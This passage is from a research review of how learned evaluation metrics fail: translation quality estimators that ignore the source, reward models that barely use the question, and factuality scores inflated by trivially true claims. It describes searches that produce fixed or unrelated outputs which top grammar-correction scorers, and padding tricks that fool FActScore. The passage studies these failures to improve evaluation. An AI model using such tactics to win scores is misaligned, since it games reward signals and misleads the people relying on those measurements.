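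Sun and colleagues also tried to test the trained scorers themselves. They shuffled the source sentences so that translations no longer matched them, and changed every label to 1.0, the worst value. They report correlations between −0.036 and 0.047 and conclude that the scorers give high scores to fluent translations whatever the source. The correlations don't support that conclusion, because no set of predictions can correlate with labels that are all the same. Even a scorer that correctly predicted about 1.0 for every mismatched pair would appear to fail. The average prediction before and after the shuffle would have shown whether the scorers responded to the mismatch, but the paper gives only the correlations.

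Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, found an even smaller difference between the results from partial and full inputs. They trained a small recurrent network to predict sentence BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with its reference. The network did not receive the reference. The correlation was 55.5 per cent from the translation alone, 55.3 per cent from the source alone and 56.5 per cent from both. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that their model can't use the relationship between the two texts.

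This conclusion is convincing for their network, but it is weak evidence about QE scorers in general. When they gave the network the translation and the reference, which is everything that BLEU uses, the correlation was only 61.5 per cent, so the network was poor at comparing texts even in the same language. The target is also a problem. Sentence BLEU had a correlation of only 11.1 per cent with human ratings in their data, so a model could predict it well and still measure quality poorly.

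### What a partial-input result can prove

These results do not prove that scorers ignore the source. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes such a result as showing that "a cue exists, not that models use it". The model given only the translation was trained separately and had only the cues in the translation to use, while the full model could also use the source.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took inference examples that a partial-input model labels correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even when cues in the rest of the input strongly favored a different label.

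Feng and colleagues mainly warn that a dataset may still contain shortcuts even if a partial-input model fails on it. They show this by hiding each label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. For example, A and B together stand for support, and A and F for contradiction. Neither word reveals the label by itself, but a model that reads both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

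Something similar happens in real data. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to their hypothesis-only model's input, its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model now correctly chooses contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. It uses the premise, but not as intended. A translation scorer could likewise use the source without testing whether the meanings match, for instance by comparing the lengths of the two texts.

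The translation results from Sun and colleagues are best understood as describing the data. They confirm, on real ratings, the low-variation argument's prediction that a scorer could often get most of the available agreement without the source. To find out what a trained scorer does with the source, researchers have to change the source and keep everything else the same.

### Swapping the source

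Gain and colleagues did this in August 2026 with three translation scorers that read the source, the output and a reference. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 translation directions from ACES, a collection of test cases for translation accuracy. For each translation $g_i$ with source $s_i$ and reference $r_i$, they picked another example $j$ in the same language pair and measured two drops in the score $M$:

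$$\Delta_{\text{src}}=M(s_i,g_i,r_i)-M(s_j,g_i,r_i),\qquad
\Delta_{\text{ref}}=M(s_i,g_i,r_i)-M(s_i,g_i,r_j).$$

The first has the wrong source and the right reference, and the second has the right source and the wrong reference. The signs of the MetricX scores were reversed because lower MetricX scores are better.

| Scorer | Original score | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Cost of wrong reference relative to wrong source | Examples where the wrong reference cost more |
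|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.43 times | 99.54% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.50 times | 96.18% |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.34 times | 74.91% |

COMET's score changes little when the source is replaced with one from a different sentence. The wrong source lowered the score for 98.17 per cent of the examples, but the average drop was only 0.042. The average drop with the wrong reference was more than ten times as large. The same pattern appeared in all 14 translation directions, with the wrong reference lowering the score by about 8 to 15 times as much as the wrong source.

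xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 react strongly to both changes. With the wrong source, xCOMET's average score fell by almost half, though the translation still matched its reference. For MetricX-24 the result depends on the direction. Into English, a wrong reference cost 1.68 times as much as a wrong source. Out of English, the two cost about the same, with a ratio of 0.99. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may rely more on whichever text is in English, but they note that their data can't separate the language of a text from its role. A test on pairs such as German–Japanese could.

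Gain and colleagues think xCOMET uses the source more than COMET does because it was trained to detect errors. xCOMET's artificial training examples of unrelated translations may also have helped, and MetricX-24 was trained on such examples too. The three scorers differ in many other ways, so the swap test alone can't establish the cause.

A large gap between the two drops is not always a fault. When the source is wrong and the reference is right, the two conflict, and it is usually easier to compare texts in the same language than in different ones. A scorer that relied on the reference would be right most of the time in ordinary use. Gain and colleagues reject relying on the reference as a standard for adequacy, because the reference is only one person's reading of the source. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could belong to either man. If the reference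 makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity is still faithful to the source but may lose points for differing from the reference.

How much do these results reveal about QE scorers? Less than they might seem to. A QE scorer has no reference to fall back on, so training may push it to use the source more than COMET does. It may also learn to rely on the fluency of the output. COMET's small reaction to a wrong source is compatible with either outcome for COMET-QE, which is a separately trained model. The swap test itself is easy to adapt, however. For a QE scorer $f$ it becomes

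$$\Delta=f(s_i,h_i)-f(s_j,h_i).$$

This number is exactly zero for IMPARA-GED because it doesn't read the source, even though its correlation on SEEDA-S is 0.971. For SOME it would be around 0.02 at most, since only the meaning score can change. If developers reported this number next to the usual correlation, users would have a much better idea of what the scorer measures.

Gain and colleagues argue that quality estimation (QE) should be the primary way to measure adequacy, rather than a substitute used when no reference exists, because adequacy is a relation between the translation and its source. They recommend that developers report tests of source use separately from agreement with human ratings. They also warn against just maximising a scorer's sensitivity to the source, since a score can shift when the source changes without reflecting what the change means.

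The case for judging adequacy against the source is strong, but moving to QE makes unrelated outputs harder to catch. COMET's score falls by 0.435 on average when the output and reference don't match, so the reference gives it good protection against a sentence like "The weather is mild." A QE scorer has no reference, so it matters a great deal whether it uses the source, and a high correlation with human ratings is not enough to show that it does.

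A scorer can even agree better with human ratings when it doesn't receive the source. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Huang and others, who asked language models to rate translations with different combinations of texts in the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when the prompt included the translation and the reference, and 0.876 when it also included the source. Gain and colleagues object that removing the source because of this result would "optimize the evaluator around its weakness".

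### Reward models without the question

A reward model rates a language model's answers to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. The question corresponds to the source in translation. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics by removing the question, replacing it with another, or changing its numbers.

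Removing the question changed the reward model's scores less than removing parts of the solution did, and it made little difference to which answers the reward model picked. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. Without selection, 64.4 per cent of the answers were correct, averaged over four sets of problems. When the reward model chose from 16 solutions, this rose to 66.5 per cent with the question and 66.1 per cent without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little.

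The effect looks larger when compared with the total gain from selection, which was only about 2 points. With four solutions, accuracy was 66.2 per cent with the question and 65.3 without it, so about half the gain was lost. With eight, the figures were 66.2 and 66.0, which suggests that some of this variation is noise.

More importantly, removing the question is a different test from supplying the wrong one. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers from the problem, so a reward model can often infer the missing question. The candidates also all answer the same question, so errors in the working may be enough to distinguish bad solutions from good ones. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with other questions, the scores changed more than when they removed the question. Changing the numbers in the question had an even larger effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word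 problems. These reward models clearly use the question when it is present, but the results give only the size of each change, not whether the scores fell as they should.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses better controls. It scores each answer with its own prompt, with wrong prompts, with one generic instruction, and with three paraphrases of the original prompt. The paraphrases are useful because they show how much a score moves when only the wording changes, and a drop for a wrong prompt means little if a paraphrase causes a drop of the same size.

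*Poolwise* also identifies a limit of common reward-model benchmarks, which only compare answers to the same prompt. The standard training method for reward models does the same, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the training loss nor the benchmark result, as with IMPARA's training pairs. But it can change which answers a developer keeps from a collection that covers many prompts.

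Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on human helpfulness ratings. One version also learned to match the average rating for each prompt. The version without this extra target did slightly better on the usual test of agreement with people, correctly ordering 76.1 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 75.3 per cent for the other version. But when each version had to pick the best 30 per cent of answers across all prompts, the version without the extra target chose answers that were 0.118 points less helpful on a scale from 0 to 4. The same happened with a smaller model.

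## Stress tests with deliberately wrong outputs

The source swap keeps the output and changes the source. A challenge set works the other way round. A researcher takes a source $s$ with a good output $h$, makes a version $h'$ with a known fault, and runs the scorer on both with the same source. Nobody has to collect new ratings, because the researcher already knows which output is worse. Over $N$ such pairs, the usual results are the accuracy $A$, which is how often the good output scores higher, and the average drop $D$:

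$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(s_i,h_i)>f(s_i,h'_i)\bigr],\qquad D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(s_i,h_i)-f(s_i,h'_i)\bigr).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

This example, including its scores, is invented to show why both numbers matter. The source sentence is "Der Zug nach Bremen fährt um acht Uhr ab".

| Output | Fault | Score | Drop |
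|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Bremen leaves at eight. | none | 0.85 | |
| The train to Bremen leaves at eight eight. | repeated word | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| The train to Hamburg leaves at eight. | wrong name | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| The museum opens at ten. | translation of another source | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The good translation scores higher than each faulty one, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. But the score drops are in the wrong order. A reader would hardly mind the second "eight", while "Hamburg" could put a passenger on the wrong train and the museum sentence would be no use to them at all, yet this scorer deducts the most for the repetition. A developer who used it to choose between the repetition and the museum sentence would get the museum sentence. Accuracy doesn't measure this problem because it compares faulty outputs only with good ones, not with each other.

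### DEMETR and the coin toss

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests translation scorers on deliberately altered translations. The team used Google Translate to translate 100 sentences from each of ten languages into English, and repaired or replaced poor translations by hand. They then altered the translations in 35 ways to produce about 31,000 examples. Some changes are minor, such as repeating the last word or dropping the final full stop. Others are critical, such as a wrong name or number. A few serve as baselines, including an empty output, the same words in random order, and an unrelated sentence. In one example of an unrelated sentence, the source is about duty-free imports from Central America and the output is about the All Blacks' last game.

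They ran 14 scorers on this set. The table gives the accuracy of four trained ones, with empty, shuffled and unrelated outputs as baselines.

| Scorer | Uses a reference | Baselines | Critical faults | Major faults | Minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | yes | 100.0% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| COMET | yes | 100.0% | 96.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| PRISM-QE | no | 97.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
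| COMET-QE | no | 77.8% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 89.9% |

COMET-QE was most accurate on the least serious errors. Karpinska and colleagues report that its accuracy on unrelated translations was around 50 per cent in all ten languages. Its average across the three baselines was 77.8 per cent, so it must have averaged about 92 per cent on the other two.

We would expect a scorer that ignores the source to have an accuracy of 50 per cent. Without the source, it has only two English sentences to compare, and if the good translation and the unrelated sentence are about equally well written, neither has an advantage. Comparing their meaning with the source's should raise the accuracy above 50 per cent. COMET's weak reaction to a wrong source left open whether having the source helps a scorer reject a sentence on a different subject. This result shows that having the source didn't help the 2021 version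 of COMET-QE do so.

COMET-QE's other results fit this reading fairly well. It had low accuracy when Karpinska and colleagues changed "he" to "she", replaced a number with another plausible one, or turned a statement into a question. The altered sentences are still good English, so only a comparison with the source can expose the fault. But it caught 99.1 per cent of the translations that ended in a doubled word and 98.3 per cent of those with one word left untranslated, faults that anyone can spot without seeing the source. Oddly, it gave the higher score to the version without a full stop 88 per cent of the time, although that fault is also visible in the English alone.

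The lack of a reference alone doesn't cause the failure. PRISM-QE, which scores translations using a translation model, also has no reference, yet it reached 97.4 per cent on the baselines. It still scored around 80 per cent for Hindi, a language its translation model had never been trained on.

Scorers use different scales, so Karpinska and colleagues didn't compare raw drops. They divided each drop by the drop for an empty output, in practice a lone full stop because most scorers reject empty text. For a QE scorer the ratio is

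$$z_i=\frac{f(s_i,h_i)-f(s_i,h'_i)}{f(s_i,h_i)-f(s_i,\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty output. They then averaged it over all examples of a fault. If the imaginary scorer gives an empty output 0.05, the ratios for the train sentence are 0.50 for the repeated word, 0.10 for the wrong name and 0.20 for the museum.

COMET-QE's ratios were 0.46 and 0.72 for the two kinds of word repetition and 0.41 for swapping two neighbouring words, but only 0.16 each for a wrong name and a reversed negation. Repeated and misspelled words lowered its score more than an entirely unrelated translation did. The other trained scorers all reacted strongly to unrelated translations and shuffled words, with ratios between 0.44 and 2.20.

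These scorers also had trouble with severity, though not with unrelated sentences. When one plausible added word changed the meaning, as in "power plants" for "plants", the ratio was only 0.03 to 0.12 across the trained scorers. It was below 0.08 for a wrong number. For a word repeated four times, it was at least 0.086, and much higher for some scorers.

Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. COMET-QE's overall accuracy was 85.2 per cent. Unrelated translations are one of more than thirty faults in the set, so if each fault counts equally, raising accuracy on them from 50 to 100 per cent would add about 1.5 points to the total.

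### Changes that keep the meaning and changes that don't

In *Pushing the Right Buttons*, Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) tested QE scorers with eight changes that alter the meaning and six that preserve it, such as removing punctuation, replacing "the" with another determiner, or capitalizing words. They included the second group as a control because a scorer may lower its score for any unfamiliar text, and a drop after a meaning error doesn't by itself show that the scorer detected the error. A good scorer should take off a little for the control changes and much more for changes in meaning.

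One study tested five quality estimation (QE) scorers on highly rated translations into English from Russian, Romanian, Estonian, Sinhala and Nepali. The best scorer, MonoTransQuest, reads the source and the translation together in one network. On the Russian data, its average score was 0.81 for the original translations, 0.78 after harmless changes and 0.66 after harmful ones. On the Sinhala data, the averages were 0.71, 0.65 and 0.64, so harmful changes lowered the score only slightly more than harmless ones.

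The averages also don't show some specific failures. MonoTransQuest lowered its scores no more for a deleted "not" or for antonyms than for harmless changes, and only slightly more for a missing or added word. In one Russian example, a man named Blackwood said he had not intended to offend Buddhism. Deleting "not" lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.82. Random punctuation lowered the score of a Romanian example much more, from 0.81 to 0.69, though these are single sentences and each language had its own trained model.

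The scorer also failed when the output was a copy of the Russian source, again giving 0.83, the same score as for the correct translation. Kanojia and colleagues suggest that the underlying multilingual model treats the two texts as equivalent unless training includes such copies. If so, MonoTransQuest does compare the source with the output, and that comparison causes the error. OpenKiwi, an older and generally weaker scorer, handled copies well for Sinhala and Nepali because it has a separate vocabulary for each language, so the copied words were not in its English vocabulary.

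Kanojia and colleagues also propose ranking scorers without human ratings, by the gap between their average scores for harmful and harmless changes. On most of the language pairs they tested, this ranking was similar to the one based on correlation with human ratings. The agreement is only rough, however. On Russian, SiameseTransQuest had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, yet its average score was 0.86 both for the original translations and for those with altered meanings.

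None of the eight harmful changes produces a fully unrelated output. The closest is a rewrite in which a language model replaces many of the content words. In the Blackwood example, this changed the people, the place and the object, but the score fell only to 0.77. The rewritten sentence still keeps the structure and much of the vocabulary of the original, so it is closer to a bad translation than to an unrelated sentence.

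### Empty, random and wrong-language outputs

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide newer and better evidence on unrelated sentences in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. They tested two scorers from 2022, a version of COMET that reads a reference and CometKiwi, which doesn't. They replaced real translations from Online-A, a system in a 2023 translation contest, with other texts. For the unrelated outputs, they shuffled good human translations from the previous year's test so that each source received a well-written sentence about something else. The table gives CometKiwi's average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

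| Output | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| Random fluent sentence | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| Random sentence, words shuffled | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.307 | 0.385 |
| Empty output | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.537 | 0.467 |

CometKiwi scored random human-written sentences 0.35 to 0.47 lower than the real translations. Its scores clearly depend on the source, because if they didn't, the random sentences should have scored about as well as the translations, and perhaps better. On average, CometKiwi gives lower scores to the kind of output that COMET-QE couldn't distinguish from a translation a year earlier.

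The tests can't show why the two differ, because nobody varied the models' design and training data one at a time. CometKiwi encodes the source and translation together, while the original COMET design encodes them separately. Developers also trained CometKiwi on direct 0-to-100 ratings, but adapted the COMET-QE version in DEMETR to ratings based on marked errors.

The results aren't fully reassuring either, because fluent English still raised scores when it had no connection to the source. In the German–English column, a random fluent sentence scored 0.14 more than the same kind of sentence with its words shuffled, though in the Chinese–English column there was almost no difference. These figures are averages, and Zouhar and colleagues don't report how many random sentences outscored the real translation of the same source, which is the figure that would compare directly with DEMETR's 50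 per cent.

Across eight language pairs, CometKiwi scored the empty output higher than Online-A's translation for 25 of 12,861 sources, or about 0.2 per cent. The worst pair was German–English, with 8 of 550. Some of those translations may have been very bad, but it is hard to see how they could be worse than no translation.

The scorers also failed on empty outputs, which are all equally useless and should get the same score. The scores instead varied widely from one source to the next. So the source can affect the score without any comparison of meaning, as it did in the source-only model that Sun and colleagues trained.

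This is also a problem for DEMETR's ratio, which divides each score drop by the drop for an empty output. On the averages in the table, a random sentence lowers the score by 0.467 for English–German and 0.347 for German–English. The ratios are 0.96 and 1.35, which reverses the order. The German–English ratio is higher only because CometKiwi's score drops so little for empty English outputs. When the scorer stays the same, the raw drops are safer to compare.

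For the wrong-language test, Zouhar and colleagues used the reference-based version of COMET. They took English sources that Online-A had translated into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and swapped the translations between languages. For example, they replaced a Russian translation with the Ukrainian translation of the same source but kept the Russian reference.

| Output | Russian required | Ukrainian required | Chinese required |
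|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the required language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation in Russian | | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation in Ukrainian | 0.797 | | 0.644 |
| Translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | |
| Random sentence in the required language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty output | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

Replacing a Russian translation with a Ukrainian one lowered the COMET score by only 0.056, although a reader who asked for Russian would find the text unusable. A random Russian sentence lowered it by 0.390. COMET therefore penalised the wrong language much less than the wrong meaning, at least when the languages were related. A Chinese translation lowered the score by 0.317, which was still less than the drop for the random Russian sentence.

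An output in the wrong language keeps the meaning of the source, as a copy of the source does, so a high score for it is evidence that the scorer matches meanings across languages. But if the scorer also has a reference, we can't tell how much of the matching involved the source.

Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of this test. They argue that it cannot determine which language the user wanted without a reference. This is plausible and consistent with the high scores MonoTransQuest gave to untranslated copies, but Zouhar and colleagues did not test it directly.

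### The WMT challenge sets

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs stress tests as a yearly contest. Researchers called Breakers submit challenge sets, developers called Builders run their scorers on them, and the Breakers then analyse the scores. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes four sets from 2025.

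CoDrift is the stress test most relevant to unrelated outputs. Its 3,326 examples, in three language pairs, begin as faithful translations, then continue with fluent text that has no basis in the source. For the train sentence, such an output might be "The train to Bremen leaves at eight. The dining car serves hot meals until midnight." A language model generated the extra text, which varies in length and in how close it stays to the topic. Lavie and colleagues report that popular QE scorers, including CometKiwi and MetricX, often give these outputs high scores.

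It is unclear how often learned quality scorers give high scores to correct but unrelated outputs, or how high those scores are. Lavie and colleagues give no figures for CoDrift. They cite a paper on it by Tan and others, but WMT's published list of 2025 conference papers does not include that paper.

A failure on CoDrift also doesn't imply a failure on fully unrelated outputs. In a faithful translation, everything in the source appears in the output, and everything in the output has a basis in the source. The dining-car output meets the first condition but not the second, while "The weather is mild" meets neither. A scorer that checks only for missing content would give the dining-car output full marks and the weather sentence a very low score. The earlier tests suggest that many scorers tend to check for missing content more than for additions, or at least have trouble with additions. In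 DEMETR, an added word that changed the meaning barely changed the trained scorers' scores, and random insertions barely changed MonoTransQuest's scores.

The other three sets are less relevant to unrelated outputs. *MSLC25*, by Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), covers low-quality translations and special cases such as empty outputs and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. Lavie and colleagues mention that some scorers gave empty text unexpected scores. GAMBIT+ compares masculine and feminine versions of the same translation, which should score almost equally. SSA-MTE uses ordinary translations involving African languages, with human ratings of adequacy. Most scorers correlated below 0.4 with those ratings, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa the correlation was about 0.1. A scorer that can barely rank real translations in a language may not recognise an unrelated sentence in it either,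 but SSA-MTE doesn't test that.

As Lavie and colleagues describe them, none of the four sets from 2025 tests fully unrelated outputs, so the contest has no results for the newest scorers on this fault. The CometKiwi result is still the closest direct evidence for a QE scorer in wide use, apart from a test set that the MetricX-24 developers built for their own scorer.

The next results are due soon, with the WMT (2026) conference scheduled for 28–29 October 2026. The Breakers were to receive their scored sets on 3 August. This year's contest has a new task in which systems must pick out translations with no errors, so that people can publish or use them without further checks. Passing an unrelated sentence would be a particularly bad mistake in this task. WMT's call for challenge sets covers the task and allows examples without a reference, which only QE scorers can rate. A set of unrelated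 outputs would be easy to make by shuffling a file of good translations.

### How often, and how bad at worst

Even a perfect test set of this kind can't be used to measure how often real systems produce unrelated outputs, because its creator decides how many to include. A scorer that fails on every unrelated sentence may do little harm if one in a million of a translation system's outputs is unrelated, but a lot of harm if one in fifty is. To measure that rate, people have to check a sample of real outputs.

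A challenge set also samples its faulty outputs without regard to their scores, whereas someone who wants a high score will keep only the highest-scoring output, which can score much higher than a typical one. Suppose that CometKiwi's scores for random English sentences, given one Chinese source, are normally distributed with a mean of 0.391 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The mean comes from the table above, but the shape and spread are assumptions for illustration. The best of 1,000 random sentences would then score about 0.65, well below the 0.787 average for real translations, and the best of a million would score about 0.78. Goto and colleagues chose "The weather is mild." from a pool of about a million sentences.

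## Searching for outputs that score well on any input

Goto and colleagues ran such searches against the grammar-correction scorers SOME, IMPARA and Scribendi. Each search produced a system that takes a learner's sentence and returns an output. They tested these systems on the 4,384 development sentences of BEA-2019, a standard grammar-correction benchmark, and compared the results with those of ten ordinary correction systems, including the strongest available.

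### How the searches worked

SOME was the easiest target because almost none of its score depends on the source. Goto and colleagues left out the meaning score because its weight is tiny, and computed $0.55\,G(h)+0.43\,F(h)$ once for each of the 1,157,370 corrected sentences in the BEA-2019 training data. They kept the highest-scoring one, which was the weather sentence.

No single sentence can pass IMPARA's similarity filter for every source, so Goto and colleagues searched separately for each source. They added two large sets of machine-corrected general text to the training corrections, for a total of 3,574,070 clean sentences. For each source, they used the filter's BERT model to retrieve the 256 sentences with the most similar vectors, then returned the one with the highest IMPARA score. For "You will be interesting in this job?", the search returned "I hope it will be a suitable job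 for me." Its similarity to the source is 0.902, just above the cut-off of 0.9, and its quality score is 0.935.

The search against Scribendi replaced a single word to make the sentence more predictable. Goto and colleagues hid the first word, used BERT to generate 64 replacements, and tried them in order of probability until one got the full score. If none did, they moved on to the next word, and if every position failed, they returned the source unchanged, which scores 0. In the job example, "You" became "What", giving "What will be interesting in this job?", which is good English but asks a different question. Perplexity fell only from 225.19 to 221.81, but the size of the drop doesn't affect Scribendi's score.

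| System | SOME | IMPARA | Scribendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary system on each scorer | 0.846 | 0.763 | 2,200 |
| Worst ordinary system on each scorer | 0.829 | 0.706 | 1,769 |
| Built for SOME | **1.013** | 0.000 | −4,384 |
| Built for IMPARA | 0.857 | **0.911** | −3,957 |
| Built for Scribendi | 0.794 | 0.587 | **4,179** |

Each constructed system easily beat all ten ordinary ones on the scorer it was built for. On SOME, the weather sentence's lead over the best ordinary system was about ten times the gap between the best and worst ordinary systems. The Scribendi system returns either a full-mark sentence or the unchanged source, so its total of 4,179 means that changing one word earned full marks for about 95 per cent of the sources.

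These scores are averages or totals of sentence scores, which Goto and colleagues call the absolute setting. In their relative setting, a scorer compares the systems' outputs sentence by sentence, and TrueSkill turns the results into a ranking. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* recommends the relative setting because human evaluations also build rankings from sentence-level comparisons. The winners were the same in both settings.

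Goto and colleagues also repeated the test with the corrections in SEEDA, some of them written by people. Among the ordinary outputs, a set of fluent human corrections scored highest on both SOME (0.846) and IMPARA (0.933). Outputs that correct nothing scored higher on both. The weather sentence again got 1.013 on SOME, and the system built for IMPARA got 0.969 on IMPARA.

The constructed systems did much worse on scorers they weren't built for. The weather system got bottom scores on IMPARA and Scribendi, and the Scribendi system scored below all ten ordinary systems on the other two scorers. Six judges made from prompted language models also placed all three constructed systems below every ordinary one.

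The one exception is the system built for IMPARA, which scored 0.857 on SOME, higher than any ordinary system, although its search never used SOME. IMPARA's quality model and the two large parts of SOME score only the output, so it makes sense that they give high scores to the same clean sentences. A high SOME score evidently doesn't depend on finding an extremely rare sentence.

### Loosely on topic or not at all

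Goto and colleagues label the weather sentence "unrelated to input" on their conference poster, and say that the job sentence is also unrelated, though it mentions "job". IMPARA's filter rejects the weather sentence but accepts the job sentence. The job sentence shares a topic with the learner's question, and BERT's similarity measures little more than shared topic. The job sentence may also be harder for a person to catch. Someone skimming a file of outputs would notice the same remark about the weather on every line, but might miss a sentence about a job next to a question about a job.

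The filter still makes the search much harder. With SOME, one pass through the collection finds a high-scoring output for every source, including future ones. IMPARA requires a separate search for each source, and the collection must contain a clean sentence close enough to that source.

With a large collection, that second condition turns out to be weak. The 1,312 sentences of CoNLL-2014, in which Maeda and colleagues found no chance match, form about 860,000 pairs, so their finding is compatible with a match for one pair in a million. Suppose that really is the rate. A collection of 3,574,070 sentences would then hold 3.6 matches for an average source, and the chance of at least one would be

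$$1-e^{-3.57}\approx0.97.$$

The actual results are in the same range. A rejected output scores 0 and the maximum score is 1, so an average of 0.911 means at least 91 per cent of the retrieved sentences passed the filter.

Scribendi's results suggest that few of these sentences were proper corrections that happened to be in the collection. A total score of −3,957 requires at least 3,957 outputs that scored −1, or 90 per cent of all outputs. Each of those was either too different from the source in spelling or less predictable than it. But nobody rated the retrieved sentences by hand, so we don't know how many were as far from the source's meaning as the job example.

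### Averaging the ranks

Most of the constructed systems did well on only one scorer, so Goto and colleagues tried combining the scorers by averaging each system's rank across them. The ranking covers 14 systems because they had constructed a fourth system for a different type of scorer. The absolute setting used SOME, IMPARA and Scribendi, and the relative setting added the six language-model judges. A lower average rank is better.

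| System | Average rank, three scorers (absolute) | Average rank, nine scorers (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, the best ordinary system | 3.00 | 3.22 |
| ENS-Voting | 9.00 | 7.78 |
| GECToR-2024 | 10.67 | 9.22 |
| EditScorer | 10.67 | 9.33 |
| Built for IMPARA | 5.00 | 10.33 |
| Built for Scribendi | 8.67 | 10.89 |
| Built for SOME | 9.00 | 12.33 |

None of the constructed systems ranks first any more, and averaging does improve robustness, as Goto and colleagues conclude. But the absolute setting is still vulnerable. The system built for IMPARA beats six of the ten ordinary systems, and the one built for Scribendi beats three. A system that outputs "The weather is mild." for every input beats EditScorer and GECToR-2024 and ties with ENS-Voting.

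The weather system has a better average rank than EditScorer because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. The weather system came 1st on SOME and tied for 13th on the other two scorers, an average of 9. EditScorer came 12th on SOME and 10th on the other two, an average of 10.67. EditScorer is far better on those other two scorers, but its lead of more than 6,000 points on Scribendi counts as only three places.

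More scorers help, as the poster also notes. Take a system that comes first on one of $m$ scorers and last of $n$ systems on all the others. Its average rank is

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\,n}{m}.$$

With 14 systems, this is 9.67 for three scorers and 12.56 for nine. In the relative setting, all three systems in the table fell below every ordinary system.

The formula assumes that the scorers fail on different outputs. But six of the nine scorers in the relative setting are language-model judges, which have also given high scores to fixed, uninformative answers. The system built to benefit from this still finished ahead of five ordinary systems. Counting similar scorers separately gives more weight to the weakness they share.

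Another limit is that no search targeted the average itself. Goto and colleagues take their table to show how hard it is to score well on every scorer at once, but each of their systems was built to score well on only one type of scorer. They leave searches against several scorers to future work and call averaging a short-term solution. In the absolute setting, the system built for IMPARA already beats the ordinary systems on two of the three scorers, so Scribendi's spelling check is the main thing holding it back.

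### Trivially true claims

Factuality scoring has a similar problem. Scorers such as FActScore split a generated text into short claims and check each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims the source supports. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score.

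Precision is the share of claims that are supported, regardless of how informative they are. If $k$ of $n$ claims are supported, adding $t$ trivially true ones raises the score from $k/n$ to $(k+t)/(n+t)$ whenever $k<n$. For example, a biography with 12 true claims out of 20 scores 60 per cent. If half of the true claims become false, the score falls to 30 per cent. Adding 15 trivially true claims brings it back to $21/35$, or 60 per cent, although the biography is now less accurate and more tedious than the original.

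In a similar experiment, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then appended uninformative or repetitive sentences. When they added enough of these sentences, FActScore rated the altered biographies higher than the originals.

They also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much weaker language model from 2019, to write whole biographies in these styles. The last column of the table gives the scores after applying their remedy, Core.

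| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies by saying almost nothing. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it, as Jiang and colleagues suggest.

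The gain depends on how much room the ordinary score leaves for improvement. For texts on culture and entertainment, uninformative writing raised Mistral's score from 81.5 to 88.7 per cent. For medical questions, which Jiang and colleagues scored with a related tool that uses web search, it made almost no difference (83.4 against 83.6 per cent).

Core works between the splitting and the checking, by choosing which claims count. It starts from a list $B$ of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists". Each claim $c_i$ gets a weight for how surprising it is given that list:

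$$w_i=\min_{b\in B}\bigl(-\log p(c_i\mid b)\bigr).$$

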